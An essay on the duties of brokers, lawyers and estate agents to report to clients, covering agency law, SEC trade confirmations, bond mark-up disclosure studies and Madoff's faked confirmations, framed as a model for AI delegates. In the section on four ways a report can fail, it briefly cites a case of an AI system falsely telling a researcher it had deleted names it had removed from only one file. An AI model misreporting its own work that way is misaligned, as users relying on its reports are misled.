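# Reporting duties of brokers, lawyers and real estate agents as a model for AI delegates

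## Why representatives have a duty to report

People who hire a broker, lawyer or real estate agent to deal with the other side give up first-hand knowledge of what that side offers. In common-law countries, the person they hire has a duty to report back to them. This general duty comes from the law of agency, the largely judge-made law on one person acting for another. For some trades, legislatures, regulators and professional bodies have added detailed rules on what a report must contain and when it must arrive.

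Clients of brokers, lawyers and real estate agents often have to accept a result or make a decision when they know the other side's position only from their representative's account. An investor tells a broker to sell 500 shares, and the broker calls back to say that they sold for $40 each. A woman suing her former employer waits in a corridor while her lawyer talks to the company's lawyer, then her lawyer tells her that the company will pay $60,000 and no more. A couple selling a house hear from their agent that one buyer has come forward, offering $15,000 below the asking price.

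### Principals, representatives and mandates

The investor, the plaintiff and the couple are principals, the people for whom someone else acts. The broker, the lawyer and the estate agent are their representatives. The legal word is "agent", but computer scientists also use that for software, so "representative" is the safer term for a person or firm. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, or whoever speaks for that side. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the representative to agree to, including limits such as selling at $39 or better or settling for no less than $50,000. An AI delegate, an AI system that negotiates or transacts on a user's behalf, leaves its user in much the same position as the plaintiff in the corridor, and researchers have begun to test how accurate its reports are.

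American lawyers take their definition of agency from the Restatements, which summarize the common law for courts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes them. Under § 1.01 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), agency arises when a principal and a representative both agree that the representative will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the representative must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Software does not qualify at present, because a comment to § 1.04, which Noam Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), classes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them.

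The principal's control over the representative explains much of the duty to report. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, notes that a principal may give new instructions during the work or withdraw the representative's authority, even if doing so breaks a contract. A principal who does not know what is going on can make little use of these powers. The couple, for example, cannot tell their agent to accept an offer they have never heard of. DeMott, who was the Reporter (in effect the chief drafter) of the third Restatement, therefore describes the duty to supply facts as facilitating the principal's control.

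### Why the principal cannot check the account

Economists treat this as a problem of information asymmetry, in which the representative knows things the principal does not. Kolt notes that the gap exists before hiring, when the principal cannot judge a candidate's competence, and persists after the work is done, because direct monitoring costs too much and performance measures can mislead. For example, a client who sat in on all of a lawyer's calls would lose most of the benefit of hiring one.

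Clients can learn only so much from results. A client who receives a $60,000 settlement can't tell from the amount whether the company refused to go higher or mentioned $90,000 to the client's lawyer over lunch. The company could correct a wrong account, but it seldom has a reason to because it assumes the lawyer passed on its offer. Its own lawyer also may not ordinarily contact the opposing client directly.

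*Motivation, Information, Negotiation*, a paper on fiduciary loyalty, distinguishes information that is expensive to obtain from information that is unobservable (the principal cannot see it) or unverifiable (she may suspect it but cannot prove it to a court). The paper argues that a strict rule of full disclosure is justified when one party lacks information of the latter two kinds. Similar reasoning supports the traditional rule that insurance buyers must disclose everything to the insurer. The argument applies more strongly to some of the three principals than to others. The investor can compare the $40 with the prices of other trades that day, because the exchange keeps a record that the broker does not control. An independent record is harder to find for a house, and the plaintiff has none unless the company's lawyer put the offer in writing and she obtains the letter.

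A representative's silence can also leave the principal legally responsible to outsiders for knowledge she never had. In *Center v Hampton Affiliates Inc* (1985), New York's highest court restated the general rule that a principal is answerable for what a representative learned within the scope of the job, even if the representative never passed it on. The rule rests on a presumption that the representative has done his duty and disclosed all the material facts. It has an exception for representatives with an adverse interest.

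The representative cannot use this rule against the principal. DeMott recounts *Zendejas v. Redman*, in which a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent withheld facts about the history of the horse, Vorst, and did not disclose that he was also acting for its owner. When Vorst proved untrainable and the father sued, the agent argued that the father could not have relied on his statements, because the law treated the father as knowing everything the agent knew. The court rejected this argument because the rule protects third parties and does not apply to disputes between principal and agent.

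### Four ways a report can fail

A representative misreports by telling the principal something that contradicts the dealings or by leaving out an offer or term that matters. Misreporting takes several forms, and evidence that exposes one may not help detect another.

The plainest kind of misreport is a false statement about dealings that did take place, as when a lawyer says $60,000 but the company said $90,000. Anyone who obtains the counterparty's version can expose it. An allegation of this kind arose at Yahoo when the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, was hiring Henrique de Castro as chief operating officer. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc*, de Castro asked for changes to his offer, and Mayer mischaracterised the original offer to the board committee, which then agreed to the changes. In a 2016 opinion by Vice Chancellor Laster, the Delaware Court of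 Chancery held only that she may have breached her duties to the company. As DeMott reads the decision, one possible breach was withholding material information about the changed pay package from the board, to which Mayer reported. Corporate lawyers disagree about how much of agency law applies to company officers.

An omission is hard for the principal to detect because there is no statement to check. If the couple's agent never mentions a second buyer, the couple would have to suspect that one exists before they could ask. A representative may also fail to mention his own inactivity. In *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), which DeMott discusses, lawyers for a prisoner on death row abandoned his case without telling him, and the time for an appeal ran out. The US Supreme Court held that they had ceased to represent him, so he did not have to bear the consequences of the missed deadline. DeMott considers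 such silent abandonment a breach of loyalty.

An accurate report can still be useless if it arrives late. If an offer expires on Friday and the principal hears of it on Monday, the principal has lost the chance to decide on it. Until a late report arrives, it looks the same as one that was omitted. Once it arrives, only dates can show that it was late, so a record of when an offer came in may matter as much as a record of its terms.

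The representative may also report a trade that was never placed, a claim that was never filed or a buyer who does not exist. The principal cannot check such a report against the counterparty's version, because there is no counterparty, and the representative can produce documents that all agree with one another. The principal has to ask someone the representative did not choose. Such a report can be false without bad faith. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites an AI system that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from only one file and they remained in the running session.

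### The general duty: §§ 8.11 and 8.12

Section 8.11 of the Restatement sets out the general duty to inform. A representative must use "reasonable effort" to give the principal any facts that the representative knows, or has reason to know, the principal would want, and any that are material to the representative's own duties. The duty extends beyond actual knowledge to what the agent "has reason to know or should know", according to a Delaware decision on McDonald's quoted by the law firm O'Melveny. An estate agent therefore can't avoid the duty by leaving a buyer's letter unopened.

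Whether a fact is "material" under § 8.11 depends on its connection to the representative's job. Another Delaware case, quoted by the law firm Duane Morris (2023), refers to "material information relevant to the affairs of the agency entrusted to them". By that test, the terms of an offer are material to someone whose job is to obtain offers. DeMott emphasises that the representative's own acts and failures to act are material too, and Kolt adds that an agent must disclose any breach of the obligations owed to the principal. The representative's private stake in the deal can also be material. In *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. v. Safeco Insurance Company of America*, the insurer Safeco argued that its own representative had taken undisclosed commissions from a company for which he was also working, and relied on a 1941 California decision under which an agent must disclose all material facts.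 The other branch of § 8.11 depends on the individual principal. If the couple have said that they care who lives in the house after them, the agent should tell them what a buyer intends to do with it, even though a different seller would not care.

The duty has limits. According to DeMott, a representative need not report a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty of confidentiality to another client. The principal can also waive the duty in advance for certain kinds of information, as when a seller tells her agent not to bother her with offers under $400,000. Company directors have less freedom to decline information, because they owe duties of their own to the company.

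Section 8.12 is narrower and more concrete. It requires the representative to keep the principal's property separate from anyone else's, and to keep and render accounts of money and other property received or paid out for the principal. Murrin and Ludlam describe a comparable English rule, from a Commercial Court decision, that an agent must give the principal copies of documents recording the transactions he carried out for the principal. Unlike § 8.11, these duties produce written records, but the records cover money, property and completed transactions. Oregon Realtors, a trade association, tells its members that the duty of accounting typically concerns earnest money, the buyer's deposit. If a seller's agent turns a buyer away without telling the seller, no money moves, so the accounts will be complete without any mention of the buyer.

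### What a principal can recover

A principal who discovers a breach can dismiss the representative and sue for damages, since American law treats breach of fiduciary duty as a tort. To recover damages, she must show that the breach caused her loss. If the representative failed to report an offer, this means showing that she would have accepted it and that the counterparty would have completed the deal. The representative must hand over any gain he made from a breach of fiduciary duty. The breach may also entitle the principal to rescission, which undoes a contract with the third party or with the representative.

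DeMott calls loss of commission the more controversial remedy. It can give a windfall to a principal who profited from the work, but it may be the only remedy available when she can prove no loss and the representative made no gain. Earlier Restatements treated forfeiture as mandatory, while recent authority leaves it to the court's discretion. Forfeiture is a remedy for disloyalty, and DeMott places the duty to inform among the duties of performance. An estate agent who conceals an offer to favour a friend therefore risks losing the commission, while one who merely forgot the offer may owe damages and keep the fee.

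### Why some trades have specific rules

A principal can use any of these remedies only if she finds out about the breach. Section 8.11 does little to help her find out, because it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to report in writing or keep a copy. A court judges "reasonable effort" afterwards, on evidence that the representative mostly controls. Kolt, citing an English treatise, says that the agent bears the burden of showing sufficient disclosure, but this does little for a principal before she is in court.

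The general law is also unclear about when a broker's duties begin and end. It took a class action, *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), to establish in Illinois that a commodities broker must explain its fees to people who are not yet its clients. The courts required this because the fees were complex and the customers had no other source of information. DeMott cites a Texas federal decision under which a broker's fiduciary duties in an ordinary account, where the client makes the decisions, begin with the order and end once the broker executes it. Read strictly, that decision leaves the report of the finished trade, which is what the investor most needs, outside the fiduciary relationship.

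American law combines general agency principles with separate rules for particular trades. Cheong and colleagues name financial advisers, real estate brokers and talent agents among these trades. A specific rule can replace "material facts" with a list, "reasonable effort" with a deadline, and a conversation with a document. An inspector can then find a breach by checking for a missing document, without having to prove what the client would have done. But a representative can comply with every item on a list and still leave out an unlisted fact that mattered, so the general duty remains useful alongside the specific rules.

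### Before the decision and after the deal

Some reports let a client make a decision, and others let the client check that the representative followed instructions. The plaintiff in the corridor has kept the decision for herself, so her lawyer reports before she chooses. The investor decided when he gave the order, so his broker reports after the deal. The rules on settlement offers, plea offers and bids for houses cover the first kind of report. Trade confirmations, the written notices that brokers send after a trade, are an example of the second.

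Under general agency law, a principal can approve a representative's conduct beforehand by consent or afterwards by ratification, and both depend on disclosure. Section 8.06 of the Restatement lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as acting for buyer and seller at once. The consent counts only if the representative has acted in good faith and disclosed the facts that "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment", apart from any that the principal already knows or does not wish to know. A principal may also ratify a deal that went beyond the mandate, but DeMott explains that the approval binds the principal only if she knew the material facts of what the representative had done. A client who approves an unauthorised settlement because of a false report has therefore not ratified it.

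Timing also changes which failures do the most damage. Before the principal decides, a late report can be as bad as none, and a rejected or forgotten offer may be recorded only in the counterparty's files. After a deal, a few days' delay usually does less harm, and the principal should have shares, money or a contract to check the report against. The greater danger then is that the representative reports a deal that never took place.

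A report on one deal may still affect later ones. DeMott notes that a principal who does not object when a representative exceeds the mandate may have widened it for the future, if the representative reasonably takes the silence as approval. If an investor set a limit of $39, reads that his broker sold at $38, and does not object, the broker may treat $38 as acceptable from then on.

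## Trade confirmations in securities markets

Stockbrokers in the United States must send customers a trade confirmation for almost every trade, under Rule 10b-10 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. An investor who hears by phone that his 500 shares sold for $40 each will also receive a document with the price, the broker's pay and other facts that a phone call could easily leave out.

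A firm may not carry out a customer's trade unless it "gives or sends" a confirmation at or before completion, roughly when the customer pays or hands over the securities. Since sending is enough, the confirmation can arrive after the money has moved. Most US trades have settled within one business day since May 2024, which is faster than mail delivery. Even a late confirmation can help the customer decide whether to use that broker again.

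### What the notice must contain

The current rule, *Confirmation of transactions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a confirmation to show the date and time of the trade and the name, price and quantity of the security. These details are enough for the customer to catch simple mistakes, such as a sale of 5,000 shares instead of 500. The time of the trade lets the customer compare the price with other trades that day. If a stock trades at $41 in the morning and $39.50 at the close, a customer who got $40 can judge that price only if he knows when the broker executed the order. The firm may leave out the time if the confirmation offers to supply it on written request.

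The firm must also state the capacity in which it acted, including whether it was acting for the other side as well. Securities law uses the word "principal" in its own way. A firm acts "as principal" when it trades with the customer for its own account, and "as agent" when it trades with someone else on the customer's behalf. The difference matters to the customer because a firm that buys the 500 shares for itself has a reason to want a low price, while a broker looking for a buyer has no obvious reason to want one.

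A broker acting as agent must name the other party to the trade or offer to do so on written request. The name can reveal that the broker sold the shares to its own affiliate, and it gives the customer somebody to contact if he doubts that the trade took place.

The same firm must state what the customer is paying it for the trade, unless a written agreement sets its pay on another basis, such as a yearly percentage of the account. A customer who agreed to a $10 commission can see whether the firm took $50. The rule also covers payments from third parties, which are harder for him to discover. For most shares, the firm must disclose whether it receives payment for order flow, meaning any benefit another firm gives it for sending customers' orders there. This includes cash, research, stock loans and help with the broker's own trading errors. A customer who sees this disclosure knows that his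 broker had a reason other than price to choose that destination. He must ask in writing to learn the source and nature of the payment.

Similar rules apply to other third-party payments. In an ordinary trade, the firm can state that it received a payment and offer the details on request. It must give the source and amount without being asked if it is helping to distribute the security the customer is buying, or working on a tender offer the customer is selling into. In those cases, a broker may have a strong incentive to recommend the deal.

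A firm trading shares for its own account charges no commission, so the rule requires it to disclose price information instead. Otherwise, a firm could hide its fee by briefly owning the shares. If a firm that is not a market maker (a dealer that regularly quotes prices to buy and sell) receives the investor's order, buys his shares at $40 and sells them at about the same time for $40.25, it must disclose the 25-cent difference. In most other own-account trades in exchange-listed shares, the firm must show the publicly reported price, the customer's price and any difference between them.

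Buyers of bonds and other debt get information about yield, the annual return implied by the price. If the issuer can repay the bond early, the notice must warn that early repayment could affect the yield. If a salesperson quotes a 6% yield that assumes repayment in three years, but holding the bond to its final date would return only 5%, the notice must show both figures. For securities backed by pools of loans, the notice must explain that the yield depends on how quickly the borrowers repay.

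Finally, the firm must disclose if it does not belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which restores customers' cash and securities, up to a limit, when a member firm fails.

For several of these items, the customer learns only that more information is available on request. The firm has five business days to answer a written request, or 15 if the trade is more than 30 days old. This keeps the notice short, but it relies on customers to read it and care enough to write. The notice is still better than none, because a customer who sees that his broker received a payment knows what to ask about.

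### The preliminary note and the 1994 amendments

A preliminary note to the rule states that the list of required items does not determine what a firm must disclose under the general anti-fraud laws "at the time of the customer's investment decision". For example, a broker who recommends a fund because it pays him a bonus may have to tell the customer about the bonus before she orders. Mentioning "other remuneration" in a notice that arrives two days later might not be enough.

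The SEC added this note in 1994 to make clear that the rule was not a safe harbour. Its release, *Confirmation of Transactions* (1994), also extended mark-up disclosure to more shares and introduced the SIPC item, the warning on loan-backed securities and a line for debt that no recognised agency had rated. The changes took effect in April 1995. The line on unrated debt was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), but the SEC removed it in 2014, after Congress had told agencies to stop relying on credit ratings. The SIPC item moved up a place as a result, but its text still uses the item's old number.

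In 1994 the SEC also considered whether confirmations were worth keeping. Settlement time was about to fall to three days, and firms including Smith Barney and AmeriTrade questioned the value of adding information to a document that customers would receive after paying. The SEC replied that customers would still need a written record to verify terms, correct mistakes and judge the quality of their trades. It looked at moving some items to the periodic account statement, but many commenters objected that a statement summarises an account and is a poor place for the details of a single trade, and the SEC kept the confirmation as the main document.

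The SEC gave way on bonds. In March 1994 it proposed that dealers disclose their mark-ups when they bought a bond to fill a customer's order, as it had in similar proposals in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Most of the 344 comment letters on the 1994 package addressed this proposal. The SEC deferred it for six months because the municipal bond industry had promised to publish trade prices. It reasoned that published prices would cover every trade and reach investors before they made their decisions. Retail bond customers did not see mark-ups on their confirmations until 2018.

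### Exceptions

Some customers receive a periodic statement instead of a notice for each trade. Someone who puts $200 into a fund every month under a written plan can get one statement a quarter, and holders of certain money-market funds get one a month. The firm must tell the customer in writing beforehand and send the statement within five business days of the end of the period. The statement lists each purchase with its date, price and any payment to the firm, so the customer gets most of the same information, but later.

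A customer can also waive immediate confirmations if a fiduciary has discretion over the account, as the SEC noted in 1994. This makes some sense for a client who has handed over the decisions, but that client is the least involved in the trading and loses a prompt check on it. The SEC can exempt other types of trade if the firm offers an alternative procedure that serves the same purpose. Municipal bonds, which states, cities and other public bodies issue, fall under Rule G-15 of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) instead of Rule 10b-10.

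### Records, examinations and penalties

Under the SEC's record-keeping rules, firms must keep copies of their confirmations for three years and keep them easily accessible for the first two. Examiners from the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, can compare the copies with the firm's order records and with trade data held elsewhere. The outside data matter most, because a firm can keep perfect copies of false confirmations, as Bernard Madoff's firm did. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and the SEC can bring fraud charges.

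A broker can hide a charge from customers by including it in the price of a trade. Brokerage subsidiaries of ConvergEx Group told institutional customers that they worked for commissions, but routed orders through an affiliate in Bermuda that took an undisclosed mark-up or mark-down on the price. A customer who checked only the commission would not have noticed the extra charge. In December 2013, the subsidiaries admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay more than $107 million to settle the SEC's case.

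### Volume and cost

The SEC (2026) estimates that 3,292 broker-dealers send 36.2 billion confirmations a year, at a cost of $25.07 billion. SEC staff counted the firms' customer order tickets and assumed one confirmation for each. They estimated that 65% of confirmations are sent on paper at 85 cents each and 35% electronically at 40 cents each.

The share of confirmations sent on paper looks doubtful, because it implies 23.5 billion mailed notices a year, or around 70 for every person in the United States. Institutions account for much of the trading and seem unlikely to want their records by post. The staff took the percentages from informal discussions with the industry and from firms' requests for exemptions, so the total is less precise than its 11 digits suggest. The total also overstates the burden of the rule. Firms use the confirmation as a bill, and the SEC describes it as long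 customary in the industry, so many would presumably send something similar even if the rule didn't require it.

The SEC (2025) had published the same estimates two months earlier and asked whether the information was useful and whether automation could make it cheaper to provide. Both notices are about renewing the approval that federal agencies need for such paperwork requirements, and neither proposes changing Rule 10b-10.

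### The bond mark-up rule of 2018

The bond market is a rare chance to test whether adding a line to a confirmation changes what representatives do. Bonds mostly trade through dealers, without a central exchange. A dealer selling from its own account earns a mark-up, the difference between the customer's price and the prevailing market price. When it buys from a customer below that price, the difference is a mark-down. Before 2018, according to the law firm Chapman, a firm had to disclose its commission on a bond trade when it acted as agent, but not its mark-up when it traded for its own account.

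Craig, Harris and Shohfi (2025), in *Riskless Principal Trades in Corporate Bond Markets*, describe trades in which a dealer arranges both sides in advance, then buys the bond and resells it at a higher price. They found that firms reported the two halves within one second of each other in 80% of these pairs. The mark-up is in effect a commission, because the dealer bears no risk from a change in price.

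The SEC approved rules on disclosing bond mark-ups on 17 November 2016, and they took effect on 14 May 2018. FINRA Rule 2232 covers corporate bonds and the debt of federal agencies, and MSRB Rule G-15 covers municipal bonds. Both require a dealer to disclose its mark-up when it trades with a retail customer for its own account and makes offsetting trades in the same bond on the same day. The requirement applies only if the offsetting trades add up to at least the size of the customer's trade, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Approves Bond Mark-Up Disclosure Rules*. The municipal rule treats individuals with total assets below $50 million as retail customers.

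Suppose a dealer buys bonds with a face value of $100,000 for $99,000 and sells them to a retail customer the same day for $100,500. If $99,000 is the prevailing market price, the confirmation must show a mark-up of $1,500, or 1.52% of that price. That is more than four months' interest on bonds that pay 4% a year. If the dealer had bought the bonds a day earlier and made no offsetting trade on the day of the sale, the confirmation could omit the mark-up.

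The mark-up depends heavily on the market price that the dealer uses. Dealers normally start from what they paid or received around the same time, and regulators' guidance sets out which other prices they may use if that one is unsuitable. Wu and Vieira (2019), in *Mark-up Disclosure and Trading in the Municipal Bond Market*, a study by MSRB staff, point out that the prevailing market price need not equal the price of the offsetting trade. If the market price had risen to 99.5 between the dealer's purchase and the sale, the mark-up in the example would fall to $1,000, or about 1.01%, even though the customer paid the same amount.

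This leaves a dealer some room to make its pricing look better. FINRA allows firms some latitude in how they disclose the market price, but they must time the calculation consistently across their trades, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Regulatory Changes Put Spotlight on Bond Pricing Disclosure* (2018). Customers and regulators can also look at prices the dealer does not control, through TRACE, the public database of corporate bond trades that FINRA has run since 2002, and EMMA, the website where the MSRB publishes municipal prices. Under MSRB guidance, if there is a large unexplained gap between what one customer received and what another paid for the same bonds on the same day, that is a reason to question whether both got a fair price.

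### The effect on corporate bond mark-ups

Customers could already look up trades on TRACE, so they might learn nothing new from the new line. *From Implicit to Explicit* (Cuny, Even-Tov and Watts, 2021) gives an example from 25 August 2016, when one customer sold bonds with a face value of $40,000 at 99.621 and another bought the same quantity of the same bond 15 minutes later at 100.877. Anyone who found the two entries could work out a difference of about $502. But some investors did not know that TRACE existed, and some did not realise that they were paying to trade.

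The researchers also considered how a notice that arrives after a trade could change its price. Customers who saw the mark-up for the first time might complain or move to another firm. A financial adviser who expected this could charge less from the start, at least on trades that would trigger the disclosure. Advisers can often tell which trades those will be, because their systems flag bonds that have just come into the dealer's stock. They also have a stake in how customers react, since the mark-up usually includes their own pay. In the paper's example, one customer sells a bond at 100 and another buys it at 102.50. The two customers' advisers take $2 of the $2.50 difference, and the dealer takes 50 cents.

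To measure the effect, Cuny and colleagues used TRACE data from six months before the rule to six months after it. They calculated a gross mark-up for each bond on each day, separately for small and large trades:

gross mark-up = (average price buyers paid − average price sellers received) ÷ average price sellers received

If customers sold at 100 and bought at 102.50, the gross mark-up is 2.5%, or 250 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). It covers both the purchase from one customer and the sale to another, so it will usually be larger than the figure on either customer's confirmation. Where no customer had sold the bond that day, the researchers looked back up to seven days for a sale. This gave them 1,034,468 observations on 11,239 bonds.

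The researchers used trades that the rule did not cover as controls, because a simple comparison of mark-ups before and after May 2018 would mix the rule's effect with everything else that happened in the bond market. They treated trades of up to $100,000 as retail and separated trades with a same-day offset from those without one. The averages, in basis points, were as follows.

| Type of trade | Before | After | Change |
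|---|---|---|---|
| Small, same-day offset | 86.13 | 76.36 | −9.77 |
| Small, no same-day offset | 108.89 | 101.77 | −7.12 |
| Large, same-day offset | 30.02 | 27.13 | −2.89 |
| Large, no same-day offset | 45.71 | 41.97 | −3.74 |

Mark-ups fell everywhere, so most of the drop of 9.77 points probably had causes other than the rule. Among small trades, those with a same-day offset fell by 2.65 points more than the rest. Among large trades, which the rule hardly affected, those with a same-day offset fell by 0.85 points less than the rest. The simplest estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between these two gaps, 3.50 points.

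Cuny and colleagues' preferred estimate, which allows for differences between bonds and between dates, is a somewhat larger reduction of 4.36 basis points, or 5.1% of the earlier average. A version with fewer controls gave 2.10 points, or 2.4%. Both results are statistically significant but small. On a $25,000 trade, the median size in the data, a reduction of 4.36 points saves the buyer and seller about $11 between them.

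The effect was largest where customers would have had the most trouble working out the mark-up themselves. It was 4.31 points for trades below $50,000 and 2.70 for trades between $50,000 and $100,000, and the researchers found no significant change for larger trades. It was 9.73 points in bonds that traded less often than the median and 3.65 in the others. This pattern supports the explanation that the line gave customers information they had not been collecting themselves.

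The data do not identify retail customers, and some individuals trade more than $100,000 at a time. They do not identify dealers either, so two trades that look like an offset may belong to different firms. These errors would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was. The effect would also tend to look smaller if advisers cut their mark-ups on all small trades, including the ones that needed no disclosure.

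### Whether dealers avoided the same-day trigger

A dealer can escape the disclosure by waiting until the next day to sell. Bond Case Briefs' *New Bond Rules Target Large Broker Fees* (2016) reports that the MSRB first proposed to cover only trades within two hours of each other, and that some SEC officials feared brokers could easily get around so short a window. The final rules cover the whole trading day. If a dealer gets the bond from an affiliate in a trade that is not at arm's length, it must look through to the affiliate's trade with an outsider. FINRA also expressly prohibits firms from delaying trades to avoid the disclosure.

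Cuny and colleagues looked for such delays in corporate bonds and found no evidence of them. Wu and Vieira, on the MSRB's staff, could test municipal bonds more directly because their data identify the dealer. They found that the same dealer made an offsetting trade on the same day for 39.6% of retail-sized trades in the year before the rule and 38.8% in the year after. They did not check whether the offsetting trades were large enough to trigger the rule, so the percentages are approximate, but widespread avoidance should have produced a bigger drop.

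Another of their measures gives slightly more reason to suspect that dealers avoided disclosure. Among bonds with retail-sized trades on a given day, the share that customers both bought and sold fell from 22.6% to 19.7%. For larger trades, where dealers had little disclosure to avoid, it fell from 23.8% to 21.7%. Wu and Vieira conclude that other factors probably drove both declines. The retail share fell by 0.8 of a percentage point more, which is consistent with a little avoidance but not much. Holding a bond overnight also exposes the dealer to a change in its price, and that may be worse for the dealer than an unwelcome disclosure on a confirmation.

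### Contrary results from municipal bonds

The municipal rule took effect on the same day as the corporate one, but the evidence that it lowered costs is weaker. Wu and Vieira found that trading costs fell after May 2018 by similar amounts for retail-sized and institutional-sized trades, and that the retail decline continued an earlier trend. They concluded that the rule had so far had no discernible effect. They were mainly looking for unintended consequences, and they did not control for changes in how easily bonds traded. Their failure to find a benefit is, if anything, more believable because they worked for the body that wrote the rule.

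Independent academics were more critical of the dealers. *Do Municipal Bond Dealers Give Their Customers “Fair and Reasonable” Pricing?* (Griffin, Hirschey and Kruger, 2023) found that retail customers paid noticeably different prices for trades of the same size in the same bond on the same day, sometimes to the same dealer. Dealers also appeared to "charge higher markups to small customers when investors are less likely to notice" (quoted in Bond Case Briefs, *Muni Market Transaction Costs Remain High, Despite Customer Protection Rules, Study Says*, 2022). The researchers compared the six weeks before the rule with the six weeks after it and found only a limited effect on mark-ups.

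Six weeks may be too short, because many retail customers trade bonds rarely and must receive a new confirmation before they can react to it. *Mark-up Disclosure Rule and its Effects on Trading Costs* (He, 2023) extends the comparison to a year before and a year after the rule, with about 20 million trades in 708,344 municipal bonds. In this preliminary draft, retail trading costs did fall after the rule, but only for the 5% of bonds with the most trades, which accounted for more than 40% of all trades.

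This seems to contradict the corporate study, which found the largest effect in bonds that traded less often. The two studies also explain the effect differently. Cuny and colleagues suggest that the mark-up line saves customers from having to estimate the mark-up, which is hardest when trades are rare. In He's explanation, customers can use the line to bargain or go elsewhere, so they need other dealers who offer the same bond. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. The corporate study includes a bond only if customers bought and sold it within seven days, so even its less active bonds trade fairly often. Many of the municipal bonds in He's inactive group would not have met that test. A mark-up line could plausibly help most where prices are hard to work out but another dealer is still available.

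He also cites a 2020 study by Harris and Mehta, which found that mark-ups on corporate bonds remained large after the rule, as evidence that the rule had no effect on them. The two findings are compatible, because a 5% cut from an average mark-up of 86 basis points still leaves about 82.

### Electronic trading as a rival explanation

Mark-ups had been falling for years before a 2018 rule required dealers to disclose them. Craig and colleagues found that the average mark-up on riskless corporate bond trades dropped from 87 basis points in early 2005 to 39 at the end of 2023. They credit the growth of electronic trading, which lowered dealers' costs and increased competition between them, and they do not try to isolate the rule's effect. Larry Harris, one of Craig's two co-authors, discloses that he is a director of Interactive Brokers, a firm that could benefit from some of the paper's recommendations.

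The effects of electronic trading are hard to separate from those of disclosure because both affected many of the same trades. Riskless trades have a same-day offset by definition, and 79% of them were retail-sized, so a drop in mark-ups on these trades in 2018 might have come from better technology. Cuny and colleagues found that mark-ups on small same-day trades were already falling relative to those on large same-day trades before the rule, which is one reason they used the additional control groups. But the gap in mark-ups between small trades with and without a same-day offset was roughly steady in the year before the rule and started to widen in the quarter when it took effect. A gradual change in technology would not easily produce that timing. The rule probably lowered corporate mark-ups a little, but it can explain only a small part of their long decline.

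### Trades without a mark-up line

FINRA estimated that about 60% of the relevant trades had a same-day offset, so a large minority of retail bond purchases still come without a mark-up figure. These purchases tend to cost more. Before the rule, gross mark-ups on small corporate trades averaged about 109 basis points without a same-day offset and 86 with one. Part of the difference pays the dealer for the risk of holding the bond, but the customer cannot tell from the confirmation how much.

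SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw suggested in March 2023 that regulators expand mark-up disclosure, and called it perhaps the simplest way to improve results for bond investors. Extending disclosure to bonds that dealers hold overnight would require dealers to calculate a market price for bonds they may have bought days or weeks earlier. The figure would then depend more on the dealer's judgement and be harder for a customer to check.

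## Madoff's false confirmations

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran an advisory business in New York that for decades sent customers confirmations and account statements for trades that never took place. The business was a Ponzi scheme that used some investors' deposits to pay others who withdrew money. It collapsed in December 2008, when Madoff confessed, and he went to prison for the rest of his life. The SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against Frank DiPascali, who oversaw most of the daily work, puts investors' losses at more than $64 billion. That figure includes the false profits shown on their account statements as well as the money they paid in.

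The complaint also describes the paperwork in detail. Its claims began as allegations, but DiPascali pleaded guilty to ten felonies. The SEC (2009) said in a later case that a court, with his consent, had deemed the facts in the complaint established.

### How the firm made its confirmations

From the early 1990s, Madoff told most customers that he bought 35 to 50 large American stocks shortly before the market rose, sold them some weeks later, and kept the money in Treasury bills and money market funds in between. He said he limited the risk with options, contracts that would pay out if the market fell. He chose large companies so that nobody would question whether enough shares had changed hands.

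Several times a year, Madoff told DiPascali that he wanted to "get into the market". DiPascali's staff then collected each stock's recent high, low, opening and closing prices, and DiPascali picked prices at which a purchase would already have made money. Suppose a stock traded between $49.80 and $51 on Tuesday and closed at $50.90. On Wednesday he could record a Tuesday purchase at $49.90, which gave the customer an immediate gain of 2%. Some weeks later, he chose a past date and price for the sale in the same way. Madoff wanted returns of between 10% and 17% a year, and in later years they averaged about 1% a month.

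Clerks typed each trade into a computer once. The computer divided the trade among the accounts in proportion to their size and printed a separate confirmation for each stock in each account. The firm had to mail hundreds of thousands of pages.

Employees used a slower method for the firm's older accounts, inventing trades for one account at a time. Financial Advisor's *SEC Charges Longtime Madoff Employee With Creating Fake Trades* describes the SEC's case against an employee, Kugel, who allegedly copied some trades from real ones he had made for the firm and based others on prices in old newspapers.

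Prompt reporting made the fraud harder. At first DiPascali could look back several days for a good price, but as customers became more sophisticated, they expected their confirmations sooner, and he had only about a day. He could still fake the trades, mostly by choosing the prices and timing of the options.

### Why the documents looked regular

An SEC exhibit lists trades for Fairfield Sentry, a fund that invested with Madoff. One entry for 20 January 2005 shows 336,990 Wal-Mart shares at $53.36, with a correctly calculated total of $17,981,786.40.

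DiPascali's staff also tried to check that every price fell between that day's high and low, since a customer could look those up. At an honest firm, the two sides of a trade usually find a wrong price or quantity when they compare records. Madoff's trades had no other side, so his staff had to catch the errors themselves.

Madoff also had to make the returns believable. He worried that a profit every month would raise doubts, especially after two articles in May 2001 questioned the consistency of his returns, so he occasionally ordered a losing trade. Accounts above $20 million could take several days to enter or leave the market, because moving billions of dollars in a day would have looked suspicious.

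Many of the people who produced these documents may have been unable to recognise a problem. The Justice Department (2009) noted that many back-office employees had little or no relevant experience in the securities industry.

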